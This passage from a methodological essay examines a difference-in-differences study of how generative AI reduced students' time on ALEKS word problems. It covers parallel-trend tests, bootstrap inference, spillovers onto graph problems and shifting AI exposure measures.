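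This objection has some force, but the movement in the wrong direction is small. For word problems, the college curve peaks only 2.5% above the old level, and the high school curve 1.2%. Apart from this bump, the quadratic shows an effect that was close to zero for most of 2023 and then grew quickly, which is plausible. Small reports that 13% of American teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. The share was 26% in 2024 and 54% in the latest survey, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Part of the last increase arose because the latest survey asked about any chatbot, while the 2024 one asked only about ChatGPT. Even so, the figures fit a steepening adoption curve better than a straight line. Rismanchian and colleagues themselves refer to a "convex underlying time path", meaning an accelerating decline.

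Other student work also changed some time after ChatGPT's release. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) reports that the average length of essay answers in online courses jumped around March 2023, about four months after the release. Answers averaged 150.5 tokens (words or parts of words) before the release and 230.1 tokens when submitted at least a year after it. Because the jump was sudden, it supports a delayed start more than a gradual acceleration.

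The linear estimate is conservative only compared with the quadratic one, since the step model gives a much smaller figure. The researchers also argue that two better-behaved models give results much closer to the linear one than to the quadratic. This is true of the logistic model. The other model, which keeps the straight ramp but allows for the earlier drift, gives −35.8% for college, which is 8.9 percentage points from the linear result and 6.4 from the quadratic. For high school it gives −37.0%, again slightly closer to the quadratic. If word problems were already taking longer before the release, the time spent on them then fell further from its level at the release than the linear model implies, so the drift is as much a reason to doubt the linear figure as the quadratic one.

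The logistic curve is a stronger alternative to the straight line than the researchers' discussion suggests. They fixed its midpoint and pace in advance, so it has one free parameter, like the linear model. It never moves in the wrong direction, its shape suits the spread of a new technology, and it fits better than the straight line in both age groups. Its end point is almost the same as the straight line's, and so is its average for college over the eleven quarters (15.7%). This agreement makes a fall of about 27% by late 2025 more credible than the straight line alone would.

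The end point also depends little on when the ramp starts. If the researchers start it three quarters later, the college slope steepens from −0.0284 to −0.0370 because a similar fall happens in less time. The total fall over the remaining eight quarters is then 25.6%.

The evidence for a steady 2.8% per quarter is much weaker, since two other curves fit better. The linear model predicts a college reduction of 37% by the end of 2026, the logistic 29% and the quadratic 74%. The linear and logistic models were almost indistinguishable at the eleventh quarter, so the data up to 2025 cannot show whether the decline was about to level off.

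### Why older students changed more

The estimates are large for high school and college, small for middle school and close to zero for Grade 5. Rismanchian and colleagues attribute this to older students doing more of their work alone, on devices that nobody monitors, which gives them more opportunity to use a chatbot. They add that the pattern matches what research on cheating and age found before generative AI existed.

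Among neighboring school levels, only the difference between middle school and high school is clear, at about five standard errors. The pattern is therefore less of a gradient than it looks, and an explanation mainly has to account for a change around the start of high school. High school students changed slightly more than college students, but the difference between the two slopes is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The difference between Grade 5 and middle school is 1.3 standard errors. The Grade 5 data include 38 graph topics, and the interval allows for a fall of up to 8.8%, almost as much as the middle school estimate.

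One possible explanation is that more high school students than middle school students use AI, whether or not they are supervised. According to K-12 Dive, surveys by the research organisation RAND found that the share using AI for homework rose between May and December 2025 from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 63% in high school. But this difference in use is too small to explain the result by itself. If the effect on log time were proportional to the share of users, the high school estimate of −31.3% would imply a middle school estimate of between −20% and −24%. The actual estimate is −9.0%, and its interval extends only to −14.9%. Middle school students who use AI must also be saving less time on these problems, or using it for them less often.

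Middle and high school students may use AI chatbots for different things. In survey results reported by Education Week (2026), 49% of middle school students and 61% of high school students used them. The most common schoolwork uses in high school were brainstorming and getting better explanations of assignments, at 37%. In middle school, the most common use was looking up facts, at 32%. A student who uses a chatbot mainly to look up facts will not finish an ALEKS word problem much sooner.

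The evidence on oversight is mixed. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), a summary of the RAND survey, notes that older students use AI more but are also more likely to think that their teachers are checking for it. Formal permission differs little by age. K-12 Dive reports that 9% of middle school students and 7% of high school students said their school allowed AI for homework. If autonomy explains the pattern, the reason is probably where students work and who is with them, not rules or fear of detection.

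Differences between the problems explain little of the gap between the middle school and high school effects. Longer problems might offer larger savings, since pasting takes about the same time whatever the length. But average times in middle school and high school are similar, at 3.9 and 4.6 minutes if the data are recorded in seconds, and college problems take much longer without showing a larger effect. Labelling errors could also shrink the middle school estimate. But by Denteh and Kédagni's formula, the middle school error rates in the two groups of problems would have to add up to about 75% to account for the whole gap, even if the high school labels were perfect.

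A comparison within a single age group would test the autonomy explanation more directly. If it is right, middle school students should have been finishing word problems faster since 2023 when they work at home in the evening, but not when they work in class. Rismanchian and colleagues do not report this comparison for ordinary coursework, although they do compare supervised and unsupervised placement tests among students entering college.

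## Would the two kinds of task have moved together without AI?

The fall in time on word problems measures AI's effect only if word problems and graph problems would otherwise have changed in the same proportion. To state this parallel trends assumption exactly, let Yⱼₜ(0) be the log time that topic *j* would have taken in quarter *t* if generative AI had never appeared. For any quarter *s* before the release and any quarter *t* after it, the assumption is

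E[Yⱼₜ(0) − Yⱼₛ(0) | word problems] = E[Yⱼₜ(0) − Yⱼₛ(0) | graph problems]

where E is the average over topics.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, show why data can't settle whether this holds. They split each event-study coefficient into two parts:

βₖ = τₖ + δₖ

Here τₖ is the effect of the treatment in period *k*, and δₖ is the difference in trend that would have existed without it. Before the release, τ is zero, so the coefficients estimate δ alone. After the release, they estimate only the sum of τ and δ. In the invented example of the mathematics website, the double difference was −0.305. That could be an AI effect of −0.305 with no difference in trend, or an AI effect of −0.2 and a difference in trend of −0.105, and data on more students would not show which.

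Researchers therefore look at the periods before the release and judge how well they indicate what would have happened afterward without AI. According to the documentation for did, a software package for difference-in-differences analysis, trends can be parallel before the event being studied but not after it, or the reverse, but the earlier periods are still evidence of how credible a particular study is.

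### The record before the release

The ALEKS data include 30 quarters from before the ramp begins, a long record for this method. Rismanchian and colleagues find no statistically significant difference in trend over that time in Grade 5 and middle school. The assumption fails in college and high school, where a joint test rejects the hypothesis that all the pre-release coefficients are zero (p < 0.001 for college and p < 0.01 for high school). Time on word problems was rising relative to time on graph problems, by about 0.7% per quarter in college and 0.5% in high school (0.0071 and 0.0046 in log time).

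The researchers also ran placebo tests with false release dates. They discarded all data from 2023 onwards, pretended that the ramp began in 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021, and estimated its slope. If the trends were parallel, each slope should be close to zero.

| False release date | College, slope per quarter | High school, slope per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.0071 | +0.0046 |
| 2019 | +0.0063 | +0.0041 |
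| 2020 | +0.0055 | +0.0036 |
| 2021 | +0.0048 | +0.0031 |

All the slopes are positive, and all except those for 2021 are statistically significant. The 2021 ramp is the shortest, so its slope is harder to estimate.

The drift of 0.0071 per quarter is small in any one quarter, as the researchers say, but it adds up to about 15% between the start of 2018 and the end of 2022, or 23% if it began in 2015. Since times on graph problems were stable, college students must have been taking increasingly long on word problems for years before ChatGPT, which the paper does not explain.

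The earlier drift weakens Rismanchian and colleagues' argument that changes in students' ability, the pace of teaching or the curriculum would have affected both kinds of problem equally. It shows that something other than AI had already affected them unequally.

Leaving out the six pandemic quarters from the start of 2020 to the middle of 2021 barely changes the main estimates. The college slope goes from −0.0284 to −0.0277 and the high school slope from −0.0341 to −0.0334. Leaving out the last quarter of the data, or every topic and quarter with fewer than 100 attempts, makes just as little difference. So no short stretch of unusual data produced the result, but the pandemic could still have had a lasting effect, such as weaker reading among students who missed school in 2020 and reached college several years later.

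### Whether the drift makes the estimate conservative

Rismanchian and colleagues reply that ignoring the drift should make AI's effect look too small, because word problems were becoming slower before ChatGPT and became faster after it. Adding a linear trend for the years before 2023 to the regression raises the estimated reductions to 35.8% for college and 37.0% for high school.

The larger figures come from a different assumption about what would have happened without AI. The researchers describe the adjusted slope as the change in slope at ChatGPT's release, which would mean comparing the actual times with a continuing drift. But their trend term covers only the quarters before 2023, and their numbers fit a drift that stops there. If every quarter had the same number of attempts, and the gap rose by 0.0071 per quarter until the end of 2022 and then fell by 0.0408 per quarter, the unadjusted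 regression would give −0.0284, as it did for college. The published adjusted slope is −0.0404, almost the same as the 0.0408 fall. For high school, the same calculation gives −0.0422, and the published slope is −0.0421.

The adjusted figures therefore appear to measure the fall from the late-2022 level. Subtracting another eleven quarters of drift gives a third set of estimates.

| Assumed path of word problems without AI, relative to graph problems | College | High school |
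|---|---|---|
| Back to roughly their average before the release | −26.9% | −31.3% |
| Constant at the level of late 2022 | −35.8% | −37.0% |
| Still getting slower at the earlier rate | −40.7% | −40.2% |

On any of these paths, the researchers are right that their main estimate is the conservative one. But the drift could have reversed. They acknowledge that the path before 2023 looks partly cyclical, which makes extending it in a straight line "a strong assumption". If word problems had reached the top of a cycle in 2022, they would have become quicker from 2023 even without ChatGPT, and the main estimate would be too large.

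A full reversal of the drift would be too small to explain the result. Suppose that AI had no effect and that by late 2025 the college gap had fallen back to its 2015 level. With equal numbers of attempts per quarter, the ramp regression would show a reduction of about 7%. With the steeper drift of 0.0103 that the researchers find when they estimate the drift and the ramp together, it would show about 10%. Both figures are well below 26.9%, although a cyclical change in the gap could be larger than the linear drift implies.

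Adjusting for a trend can also reverse a result. Rambachan and Roth re-examined a study of American laws that required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions. Women who were students under these laws were less likely to be employed as adults, but their employment had already been falling relative to the comparison group. After extending that decline in a straight line, Rambachan and Roth found that the laws had a positive effect instead of a negative one. The ALEKS adjustment is less dramatic because the drift and the later change are in opposite directions.

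### How much a passed test is worth

The middle school data passed the test that the college and high school data failed, but this is weak evidence of parallel trends. Suppose AI had no effect in middle school, and word problems had been getting quicker by about 0.3% per quarter relative to graph problems since 2015. With equal numbers of attempts per quarter, the ramp regression would give a slope of −0.0086, the same as the published estimate. If the estimate of the drift is about as precise in middle school as in high school, a test would detect a drift this large only about half the time.

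In *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Roth shows that this problem is common in economics. He found 70 papers in three leading journals that used an event-study plot, and could analyse 12 of them in detail. For each one, he calculated how steep a difference in trend would have to be for the usual test to detect it half the time, and how much bias a difference that steep would cause. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a nominal 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a difference in trend its data could rule out.

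The test is weak even in a simple case with one period before the treatment and one after, equally precise estimates, no true effect and a steady difference in trend. That difference moves both estimates away from zero by the same amount. If the test detects it half the time before the treatment, the difference will also produce a false "effect" half the time afterwards, ten times as often as the nominal 5%. The bias grows over later periods, though having more earlier periods makes a steady trend easier to detect.

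Relying on samples that pass the test can also bias the results. When the trends differ, samples often pass because random noise happened to hide the difference, and the same noise can distort the later estimates. In most of the cases Roth simulated, the bias was worse among samples that passed than among all samples. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) uses simulations to measure how often a study finds an effect that does not exist. With a difference in trend of 0.1 standard deviations per period, this happened in 71.7% of all samples and in 24.9% of those that passed, which is still nearly five times the nominal rate of 5%.

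One remedy is to reverse the usual test, which assumes that trends are parallel unless the data show otherwise. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) develops tests that assume a meaningful difference unless the data show that it is negligible, so an imprecise study fails instead of passing. Its re-analysis of an earlier study's data casts doubt on effects that could have come from differences in trend too small for the usual tests to detect. However, as *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) points out, even this approach cannot rule out a difference that begins only after the treatment.

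### Bounding the difference in trend

Rambachan and Roth propose replacing the pass-or-fail test with a limit on how wrong the assumption may be. One version of the limit is

|δₖ₊₁ − δₖ| ≤ M × (largest change in δ between neighbouring periods before the release)

With M = 1, the difference in trend may change in each period after the release by up to the largest change in any period before it. The researcher calculates which effects are possible under that limit, then raises M until zero is one of them. The value of M at which this happens, called the breakdown value, shows how strong an assumption is needed to rule out zero effect.

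Their example is a study of France's July 2009 tax cut for restaurants. The effect on restaurants' profits in 2009 remains distinguishable from zero until M reaches about 2. The average effect over four years cannot be distinguished from zero even at M = 1, because small differences in trend can accumulate from year to year.

Accumulation matters even more over the eleven quarters of the ALEKS study. From late 2022, the college gap fell by an average of 0.0404 per quarter. If the gap had ever changed by that much from one quarter to the next before the release, M = 1 would allow a difference in trend large enough to explain the whole fall. Rismanchian and colleagues plot the quarterly coefficients but do not calculate these bounds.

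Rambachan and Roth recommend this limit when the concern is sudden shocks. For slow changes, they limit how much the slope of δ can change from one period to the next. A limit of zero extends the earlier trend in a straight line. To explain the college result without AI, the slope would have to fall every quarter by about 0.0079, more than its entire initial upward value of 0.0071. By late 2025, word problems would be getting about 8% quicker each quarter relative to graph problems. A gradual continuation of whatever caused the earlier drift is therefore unlikely to explain the result, so a non-AI explanation would need a new cause that appeared after 2022 and affected word problems in particular.

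### Choosing a better comparison group

A researcher can also respond to a failed test by changing the comparison, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of occupations. In an ordinary difference-in-differences regression, unemployment rose 1.2 percentage points more in occupations highly exposed to language models than in less exposed ones, with a standard error of only 0.2 points. But unemployment had clearly been following different trends in the two groups before ChatGPT.

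The researchers therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences. For each exposed occupation, this method weights the less exposed occupations so that their average follows a similar path before the release. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the comparison group's later outcomes. With this method, the estimated rise in unemployment shrank to 0.2 percentage points on average. Most of the apparent effect had come from comparing occupations that were already on different paths, a bias that the original estimate's small standard error did not reflect.

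A similar analysis of ALEKS would give more weight to the graph topics whose times had moved most like those of word topics before 2023. It might not work. If times on nearly all graph topics were flat, no weighting of them would reproduce the upward drift in word-topic times. Rismanchian and colleagues do not report trying this.

### One date for a gradual change

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 only approximately marks the arrival of useful AI. Some people used language models before then, and many others started months or years later.

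The tools also kept improving. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that the exposure of customer service jobs rises from about 50% with early language models to over 80% with models that can also reason about images and other media. A gradual change that begins in 2023 therefore reflects both the spread of AI use and the improvement of the models, and the ALEKS data can't be used to separate the two.

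Rismanchian and colleagues tried four starting dates for the ramp, including the two compared earlier.

| Date of the break | College slope | College, total by late 2025 | High school slope | High school, total by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | −0.0284 | −26.9% | −0.0341 | −31.3% |
| Early 2023 | −0.0312 | −26.8% | −0.0372 | −31.1% |
| Spring 2023 | −0.0341 | −26.4% | −0.0403 | −30.4% |
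| Summer 2023 | −0.0370 | −25.6% | −0.0434 | −29.3% |

The total is nearly the same for all four dates, so the exercise can't show when the change began. Rismanchian and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes partly to fitting a straight ramp to an accelerating decline, and do not count them as further evidence for a causal effect. Another cause that started in the middle of 2023 would produce much the same table.

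### How certain the estimates are

Standard errors depend on which observations the researcher treats as independent. Rismanchian and colleagues cluster them by topic, which allows measurements of the same topic to be correlated but treats different topics as independent. When they also allow for correlation between topics in the same quarter, the standard error rises from 0.0047 to 0.0064 for college and from 0.0039 to 0.0066 for high school. The 95% interval for the total reduction widens from 19%–34% to about 16%–36% for college, and from 25%–37% to about 21%–40% for high school.

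They also assigned the labels "susceptible" and "resistant" to topics at random 1,000 times and estimated the slope each time. Slopes as large as the real ones were rare (p < 0.001 for both college and high school). The result was the same when they shuffled labels only among topics with similar average times before 2023, so a difference in difficulty between word and graph problems is unlikely to explain the real slopes.

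Shuffling the labels shows that times changed differently for word problems than for graph problems, by more than chance would plausibly produce, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference. If reading skills had declined and slowed students on every word problem, random labels would almost never reproduce the resulting difference either.

#### The bootstrap that gave a p-value of 1

A third check, the wild cluster bootstrap, gave a very different result, with a p-value of 1.00 for both college and high school. This procedure fits the model with the AI effect set to zero and calculates each topic's residuals, the differences between its actual and fitted times. In each of 1,000 rounds, for each topic, it randomly either keeps the residuals or reverses all their signs. It then adds them to the fitted times and estimates the effect again. The p-value is the share of rounds with a test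 statistic at least as extreme as the one from the real data.

Rismanchian and colleagues set this result aside as uninformative. They argue that the quarter fixed effects absorb nearly all the variation in the ramp, which leaves almost no variation for the procedure to use.

This explanation doesn't hold because the topic and quarter fixed effects would leave about 52% of the ramp variable's variance, with 134 word topics and 200 graph topics observed equally often in all 41 quarters. In the fifth quarter after the release, for example, the variable is 5 for every word topic and 0 for every graph topic. The quarter fixed effect subtracts the same constant from both, so the difference remains. If the fixed effects left almost no variance, the ordinary standard errors would also be very large.

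The researchers also apply the explanation inconsistently. For the placement tests, they dismiss the bootstrap result for unsupervised students (p = 0.496) but accept it for supervised students (p = 0.995), although both analyses use the same 70 items and the same kind of ramp.

*Wild Bootstrap Inference for Wildly Different Cluster Sizes* (MacKinnon and Webb, 2017), which the researchers cite, shows that the bootstrap fails when only a few clusters receive the treatment. That should not be a problem here, because 134 of the 334 topics were treated.

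Still, the p-value of 1.00 is probably the result of a calculation error and is not evidence that AI had no effect. The real college estimate is about six standard errors from zero, so data simulated without an effect would have had to produce a result at least that extreme in practically every round. The software may be the cause. According to its documentation, the fwildclusterboot package's option for removing fixed effects cannot be combined with regression weights, and the ALEKS regressions are weighted. Rismanchian and colleagues were right to distrust the result, but the reason they gave was wrong, and the study still lacks a working version of this check.

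#### Hundreds of topics, two groups

Even a working bootstrap by topic would treat the topics as separate pieces of evidence. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, advises against using clusters smaller than the units that received the treatment. Here it is debatable which units those are, because each topic has its own label but ChatGPT reached all the word problems at once. A decline in reading skills or a new way of teaching word problems would also affect them all at once. If such shocks matter, the study in effect compares two groups, however many topics each contains.

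Suppose random noise in each topic's quarterly log time has a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over 134 word topics and 200 graph topics reduces the noise in the gap between them to about 0.022. A shock that affects all word problems together, with a standard deviation of 0.05, would raise the total noise in the gap to about 0.055, and even an unlimited number of topics would not bring it below 0.05. The researchers allowed topics to be related within a quarter, which captures such a shock if it lasts for one quarter, but not if it persists for years.

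Clustering standard errors by type of problem would leave only two clusters, one of them treated, which is too few to estimate those errors reliably. MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, note that with so few treated clusters the usual tests produce significant results far too often, while versions of the bootstrap can produce them far too often or far too rarely.

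The gap's history gives a rougher but more relevant measure of uncertainty. The steepest slope from any of the false release dates before ChatGPT was a quarter as large as the real one for college and about a seventh as large for high school, so the fall after 2022 was unusual compared with the preceding years. But the false dates share most of their data, so they amount to far fewer than four independent trials and cannot support a p-value as small as 0.001. Rismanchian and colleagues treat the study times as supporting evidence and base their main causal claims on the placement tests, where they can compare supervised with unsupervised students and where the trends before the release pass their checks.

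## Do the resistant tasks stay unaffected?

Even if word problems and graph problems would have moved together without AI, the comparison gives AI's effect on word problems only if AI leaves graph problems alone. Economists call an effect of AI on the comparison tasks a spillover. The design subtracts it along with everything else that happened to those tasks. Suppose AI cuts the time for susceptible tasks by 20%. The estimate then depends on what AI does to the resistant ones:

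| AI's effect on resistant times | Calculation | Estimated effect on susceptible times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 ÷ 1.00 = 0.80 | −20% |
| −10% | 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89 | −11% |
| −20% | 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 1.00 | None |
| −30% | 0.80 ÷ 0.70 = 1.14 | +14% |
| +5% | 0.80 ÷ 1.05 = 0.76 | −24% |

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, show that when trends are parallel but spillovers are unknown, a difference-in-differences estimate equals the effect on the treated group minus the effect on the comparison group, and the data alone cannot separate the two. They illustrate this with a study of New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase that used restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison. Employment per restaurant rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania, so most of the estimate of 2.75 comes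 from Pennsylvania. If employment fell there because workers crossed the border for better pay, the law could have had little effect on employment in New Jersey, or even a negative one.

The ALEKS estimates look safer because times on graph problems were stable, so the gap comes from word problems. But AI could have affected graph times while something else cancelled out the effect. Suppose that without AI, graph times would have risen or fallen by at most 10% by late 2025. AI's effect on them would then be between a 9% fall and an 11% rise, and its true effect on college word problem times would be a fall of 19% to 34%, compared with the estimated 26.9%. AI could have had no effect on word problems only if it made graph problems take 37% longer and something else offset the whole increase.

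The direction of a spillover is often easier to judge than its size, and Mealli and Viviens show that the direction alone puts a bound on the true saving. If AI also speeds up the resistant tasks, the true saving is at least as large as the estimate. If AI slows them down, the true saving is no larger than the estimate. If AI affects the susceptible tasks more than the resistant ones, the estimate has the right sign, whichever direction the effects take.

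### AI can help with resistant tasks too

A student who cannot paste a graph problem into a chatbot can still type in two points, ask for the slope of the line through them, and then draw it. This makes graph problems quicker too, so the design understates the time AI saves on word problems. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) describes the same bias in studies of regional policies that also benefit nearby areas.

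Researchers who have records of AI use sometimes correct for this by dividing the double difference in the outcome by the double difference in use. Suppose students use AI for half of word problems and a tenth of graph problems, and each use lowers log time by 0.4. Average log time then falls by 0.20 for word problems and 0.04 for graph problems, a difference of 0.16. Dividing this by the difference in use, 0.4, gives the correct effect per use, a fall of 0.4 in log time, or 33% less time.

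*Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) shows that when use also changes in the comparison group, this calculation works only if use has the same effect in both groups. If AI lowers log time by only 0.1 when students use it for graph problems, the calculation gives a drop of 0.475 for word problems, which is a 38% time saving instead of the true 33%. The effects are unlikely to be equal here, because researchers chose the resistant tasks because AI helps less with them. The calculation also requires records of AI use, which ALEKS doesn't have.

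### Where the saved time goes

People may also put the time they save into the resistant tasks. Suppose a student spends 40 minutes a week on word problems and 40 on graph problems, and a chatbot saves 8 minutes on the word problems. If the student uses 2 of those minutes to do the same graph problems more carefully, graph times rise by 5%, and the estimated saving on word problems is 24% instead of 20%.

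Studies that count output have the opposite bias. If AI raises output of the susceptible tasks by 20%, and people use the time it frees to produce 5% more of the resistant ones, the estimated gain is only 14%.

The best evidence on where time goes comes from a randomised experiment on 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the company's office software. (Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft.) Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, down from 11.7, while replying to about as many conversations. Their time in video meetings rose by 0.08 hours from 5.2, a change small enough to be due to chance. Using meetings as the comparison for email would have raised the estimated saving in email time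 from 11.1% to 12.4%.

That bias is small, although meetings are not an ideal resistant task because Copilot can summarise them. The experiment also doesn't show what workers did with the time they saved. They had 1.4 more hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes, but spending less time on email would create such blocks whatever they did instead.

In the Korean survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, AI users reported 3.8% less working time, and the share of their time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Time saved and spent on breaks does not lengthen the resistant tasks, so it does not bias the comparison. However, workers reported that AI had made 10 of 156 tasks slower, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints. A researcher might well choose such tasks as the resistant group, which would make the design overstate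 AI's benefit. These slowdowns may be partly due to chance, since some tasks had as few as 30 respondents.

### Skills that carry over

Word problems and graph problems use some of the same algebra. If students practise less because a chatbot solves their word problems, they may become slower at graph problems, which would make the estimated saving too large. If they instead learn the algebra from the chatbot's explanations, they may become faster at graph problems, and the estimate would be too small.

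Rismanchian and colleagues cite two sets of randomised experiments in which using AI harmed people's skills. Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high school students practise mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Access improved their results by 48% during practice but lowered them by 17% in a later exam without AI. Liu and colleagues found that people who had received AI help later performed worse without it and were less persistent.

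These findings leave the direction of bias unclear for a study that measures time. A student with weaker algebra needs longer to solve a graph problem, but a less persistent student may guess or give up sooner. The two effects could also cancel out and leave graph times stable.

### Changes in the mix of tasks and people

AI can also change which tasks appear in the data. Suppose half of a help desk's requests take 5 minutes and half take 15, for an average of 10. If a chatbot starts answering the quick ones before they reach the staff, the average recorded time rises to 15 minutes, although nobody works more slowly. The design would then make AI appear to slow the work down. A separate fixed effect for each type of request removes this bias if the data distinguish the types. The ALEKS study has one for each topic, so a shift from easy topics to hard ones does not bias its estimates.

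A topic fixed effect does not account for changes in which students reach the topic. ALEKS uses a student's earlier answers to judge what they are ready to learn, and Rismanchian and colleagues warn that pasted answers can earn credit for knowledge the student lacks. Such students may reach graph topics less prepared than earlier students did and take longer, which would inflate the estimate. In their analysis of test results, they avoid a similar problem by using only questions that ALEKS assigns independently of its assessment of the student's knowledge, which make up one question in 30, but their data on learning times have no equivalent.

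The mix of workers can change too. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; updated November 2026) compares American occupations between early 2023 and early 2026. For each additional standard deviation of growth in AI exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%. Among full-time workers, the share with a bachelor's degree rose by 1.8 percentage points. Average pay or output per worker in exposed occupations could therefore rise simply because the remaining workers are older and better educated. The researchers do not claim that AI caused these shifts, but they distort a comparison of averages whatever their cause.

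### The moving boundary

Tasks can also stop being resistant. Rismanchian and colleagues call the boundary between their two kinds of problem "a moving target". New products have weakened, one at a time, the obstacles that keep students from handing graph problems to a chatbot:

- **September 2023:** OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could analyse images, at first only for paying subscribers, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and talk to some users*. A student could now upload a picture of a graph problem and ask where the line should go, but still had to draw it.
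- **October 2024:** Anthropic demonstrated a version of Claude that operates a computer.
- **January 2025:** OpenAI released an agent that types, clicks and scrolls in its own browser, described in its *Introducing Operator* (2025). According to *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), also by OpenAI, the company trained the underlying model to use on-screen buttons, menus and text fields. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Introducing Operator*, notes that access required a subscription of $200 a month.
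- **July 2025:** OpenAI built the agent into ChatGPT as "agent mode".

The ALEKS data end in September 2025, so agent mode overlaps with only the last quarter. Leaving out that quarter barely changes the estimates, so agents cannot have distorted them much. Image input is a bigger concern because it was available for the last eight of the eleven quarters. If it saved time on graph problems, the estimates for 2024 and 2025 are too small. Graph times stayed stable, so any such saving was probably modest, perhaps because students still had to draw the answer themselves.

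Newer data will be harder to use. Dominski and colleagues say that agents came into wide use at work in January 2026. Once students also use agents that can read a graph and draw on it, the format of these problems will no longer make them resistant.

Sorting tasks by how well a model does them, rather than by format, creates a different problem. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models more than 12,000 examples of text-based work tasks. Experienced workers then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The models' success rate declined only slightly as tasks got longer. If models succeed on 60% of tasks of a given length, they succeed on about 53% of tasks that take a person ten times as long. The best models of spring 2024 succeeded on about 67% of six-minute tasks and 44% of tasks that take about five days.

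These tasks therefore do not become clearly resistant at any length. A comparison group of five-day tasks would contain many that AI could already do. Newer models also improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On 1.5-hour tasks, success rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If people's time savings follow these success rates, comparing short with long tasks would subtract out most of the effect of better models.

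METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that success on software and research tasks fell much more steeply with task length than Mertens and colleagues did. At that rate, making a task ten times as long would lower success from 60% to about 34%. Length would then separate the two groups better, but the dividing line would move quickly as models improved. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the results differ because many of METR's tasks have a definite right answer. Their sample excludes tasks where AI has little potential to save time, and their prompts gave the models all the necessary information. Their results therefore do not apply to tasks like the ALEKS graph problems, where the obstacle was getting information in and out of the model.

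### Ending the sample early

The simplest remedy is to end the data before AI can do the resistant tasks. In one study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, for example, the data end at ChatGPT's release. For ALEKS, a researcher could end the data in September 2023, before image input became widespread.

This would leave only three quarters of the ramp. By then, the fitted linear curve shows a fall of 8% for college students, the logistic curve a fall of 6%, and the quadratic curve a rise of about 2%. The comparison would be cleaner, but the effect would be small and hard to distinguish from noise. The result would also apply only to the tools and habits of 2023.

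### Re-labelling tasks by date

Researchers can instead update the labels as AI improves. Dominski and colleagues divided the tasks in the O\*NET database into 99,157 smaller pieces. Three language models rated each piece against descriptions of four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Average exposure across occupations rises from 12 on a 100-point scale in the first stage to 27, 36 and 45 in the next three.

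Using the same pieces, raters and questions at every stage matters because a change of method can look like a change in AI. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that old scores are dated measurements and that researchers should renew them. Yet its ratings classify many more tasks as unexposed than GPT-4's ratings for Eloundou and colleagues did. This was because the new raters had to base their judgements on evidence about current systems and working conditions, not because AI had become weaker. A study that switched from the old labels to the new ones would wrongly suggest that AI had become less useful for many tasks.

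The dates are also uncertain. Dominski and colleagues place the release of agents in May 2025 and their wide use eight months later. The three language models' answers differ most on how much agents added.

Re-labelling also creates bad comparisons. Suppose AI is still making word problems 3% quicker each quarter when an agent makes graph problems 5% quicker in its first quarter. Using word problems as the comparison would give an estimated effect of only 2%. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show that standard regressions include such comparisons when treatment begins at different times. Researchers can restrict the comparison to tasks that are still resistant, but that group shrinks as AI improves. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) points out that once every unit is treated,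 no method that uses a comparison group can recover the effects in later periods.

### Graded exposure

If no task is fully resistant, a researcher can compare tasks with more and less exposure. The regression has the same form, but each task gets an exposure score instead of a label of 0 or 1. Callaway and colleagues give the example of a 1991 increase in the American federal minimum wage, which applied everywhere and so left no untreated state. An economist instead compared states by the share of teenagers who had earned less than the new minimum.

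This approach needs a stronger assumption than ordinary parallel trends. Tasks with low exposure must show both how highly exposed tasks would have changed without AI and how those same tasks would have responded to low exposure.

Suppose AI saves 5% on tasks with low exposure and 25% on tasks with high exposure. If the highly exposed tasks are longer and AI would have saved 15% on them even at low exposure, the additional exposure accounts for only 10 points of the 20-point gap. The other 10 come from differences between the tasks. Callaway and colleagues call this part selection bias. Tests on data from before the release cannot detect it, because no task had any exposure then.

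The regression also gives most weight to tasks with roughly average exposure. If AI saves time only on tasks with very high exposure, a single coefficient will describe its effect poorly.

Dominski and colleagues also compare the score with actual use. Across 141 occupations, they find that the share of workers who use generative AI correlates more strongly with the growth in exposure (0.71) than with the level of exposure at the agent stage (0.57). They still describe their estimates as differences between occupations, not as causal effects.

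### Adding a third comparison

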